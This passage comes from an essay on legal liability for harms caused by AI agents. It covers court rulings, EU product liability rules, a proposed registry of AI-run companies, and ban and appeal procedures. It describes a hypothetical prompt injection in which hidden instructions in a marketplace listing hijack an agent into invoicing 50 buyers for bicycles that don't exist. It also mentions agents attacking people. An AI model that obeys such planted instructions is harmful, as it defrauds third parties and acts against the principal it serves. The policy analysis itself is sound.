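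Suits against developers have had mixed results. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that its system made mistakes. In California, a federal court let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes software that employers use to screen applicants, and in 2025 let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of other applicants too. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court treated the user as the one accessing Amazon, which shifts responsibility towards principals.

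The EU's revised product liability directive covers products sold from December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Producers must pay for injury, damaged property or destroyed data caused by a defect, even if they were not negligent. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to a reputation, and it exempts free open-source software that is not supplied commercially. It would not help Shambaugh or a buyer whom Marta's agent had cheated.

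Suppose a criminal hides instructions in a marketplace listing, and Marta's agent follows them and sends 50 buyers invoices for bicycles that don't exist. If the principal is strictly responsible, Marta owes the buyers all of the €5,000 they lose. This rule is simple, the buyers know whom to claim from, and principals have a reason to set narrow scopes and stop an agent that misbehaves. But Marta may have set a sensible scope, while the marketplace could have screened its listings and the developer could have made the agent harder to hijack. If only Marta pays, neither the marketplace nor the developer has much reason to improve.

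*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of prevention in a way that courts could adopt. Developers build ways for agents to prove who authorised them and for what. Organisations that deploy agents set the identity rules and renew credentials when the underlying model changes. Cloud platforms tie credentials to one computing environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

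If the buyers had to establish who had failed at which task, they would have to pursue three defendants, perhaps for years. It would be better for Marta or her insurer to pay them first and then recover a share from whichever company failed, as EU banks refund a customer before claiming from a payment app. For MJ Rathbun, the result would have been the same as under strict responsibility, because the operator had chosen free software, spread the work over several companies' models and told the agent not to ask.

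### A public registry of agents

Strict responsibility does little if the principal is broke, abroad or impossible to find. Arbel and colleagues add that punishing only principals would be like punishing Walmart, but never the employee, for murders the employee committed. They propose the A-corp, a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people, and a national registry of such companies.

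The registry would list each company's owners, the public keys that may act for it and the limits on each key. For example, a key might be able to commit the company to at most $10,000, in one market, until a set date. A shop would check an agent's signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, and a purchase outside the limits would fail.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to join a registration scheme voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to insist on a registered driver, and some sellers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The law would therefore have to require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and require businesses to check for registration. A business that didn't check might share the liability. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

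The proposal deals with liability better than with privacy. The article compares the registry to card payments, where the shop does not learn the customer's name unless the law compels disclosure, but it also says that A-corps publicly tie AI actions to known humans. These descriptions can't both be true of the same record. Even if the owner's name stayed sealed, an agent that showed the same company certificate everywhere would be as easy to track as a wallet in AgentBook.

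A company may also own almost nothing. If Marta's A-corp had only €10 in its account, the 50 buyers would share that €10, unless the law also required insurance or a minimum amount of capital. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm, which brings back the dispute over what Marta should have foreseen. It is also unclear whether publishing a blog post counts as an economically significant action. If it does, anyone who uses an agent to publish anonymous criticism would have to register a company first.

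### When a ban should end

Harsh bans were easier to tolerate when people could return under a new name. If a forum requires personhood credentials, it can ban someone at 16 and still keep her out at 60, as long as her credential produces the same pseudonym. Adler and colleagues warn that such enforcement will also catch people who broke a rule by accident, and say that users must be able to find and understand the rules beforehand.

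An agent gives its principal new ways to break rules by accident, since it may misread an instruction or be hijacked by a criminal. A lifetime ban is hard to justify in either case if Marta had set a reasonable scope and stopped the agent as soon as she heard of the problem. The forum could suspend her right to send agents for three months and let her go on posting herself. A principal who ignores complaints for six days deserves a longer suspension, even if nobody told the agent to attack. A permanent ban makes more sense for someone who ordered the attack or keeps letting attacks happen.

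A service needs an appeal process to tell these cases apart. Marta can appeal without giving her name, because her phone can produce the same pseudonym again, which proves that the appeal comes from the person the forum suspended. The forum would have to tell her which act it objected to and when it happened. She could then show the scope she signed and the agent's log for that act, without the rest of the day's entries. The log is better evidence if a separate program kept it, since a hijacker could have altered the agent's own records.

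Someone other than the moderator who imposed the ban should decide the appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give reasons for suspending an account, to accept complaints for at least six months, and not to decide them by software alone. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints, so a volunteer-run forum may offer no appeal. Shared ban lists make this worse, because such a forum's mistake would shut Marta out of other services too. Those services should accept entries only from forums that hear appeals. Once a forum removed her pseudonym from its list, her phone could pass the check everywhere again.

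Anyone can claim that a criminal hijacked their agent, and the forum often won't be able to disprove it. The forum can still believe each person once, because a troll with only one pseudonym there can't come back as a newcomer and make the same excuse again. A marketplace has to be stricter, because a single fraud may bring in far more than it costs to rent a credential whose holder hasn't used the excuse yet. It could accept the excuse but hold the seller's payments until buyers confirm that the goods have arrived.
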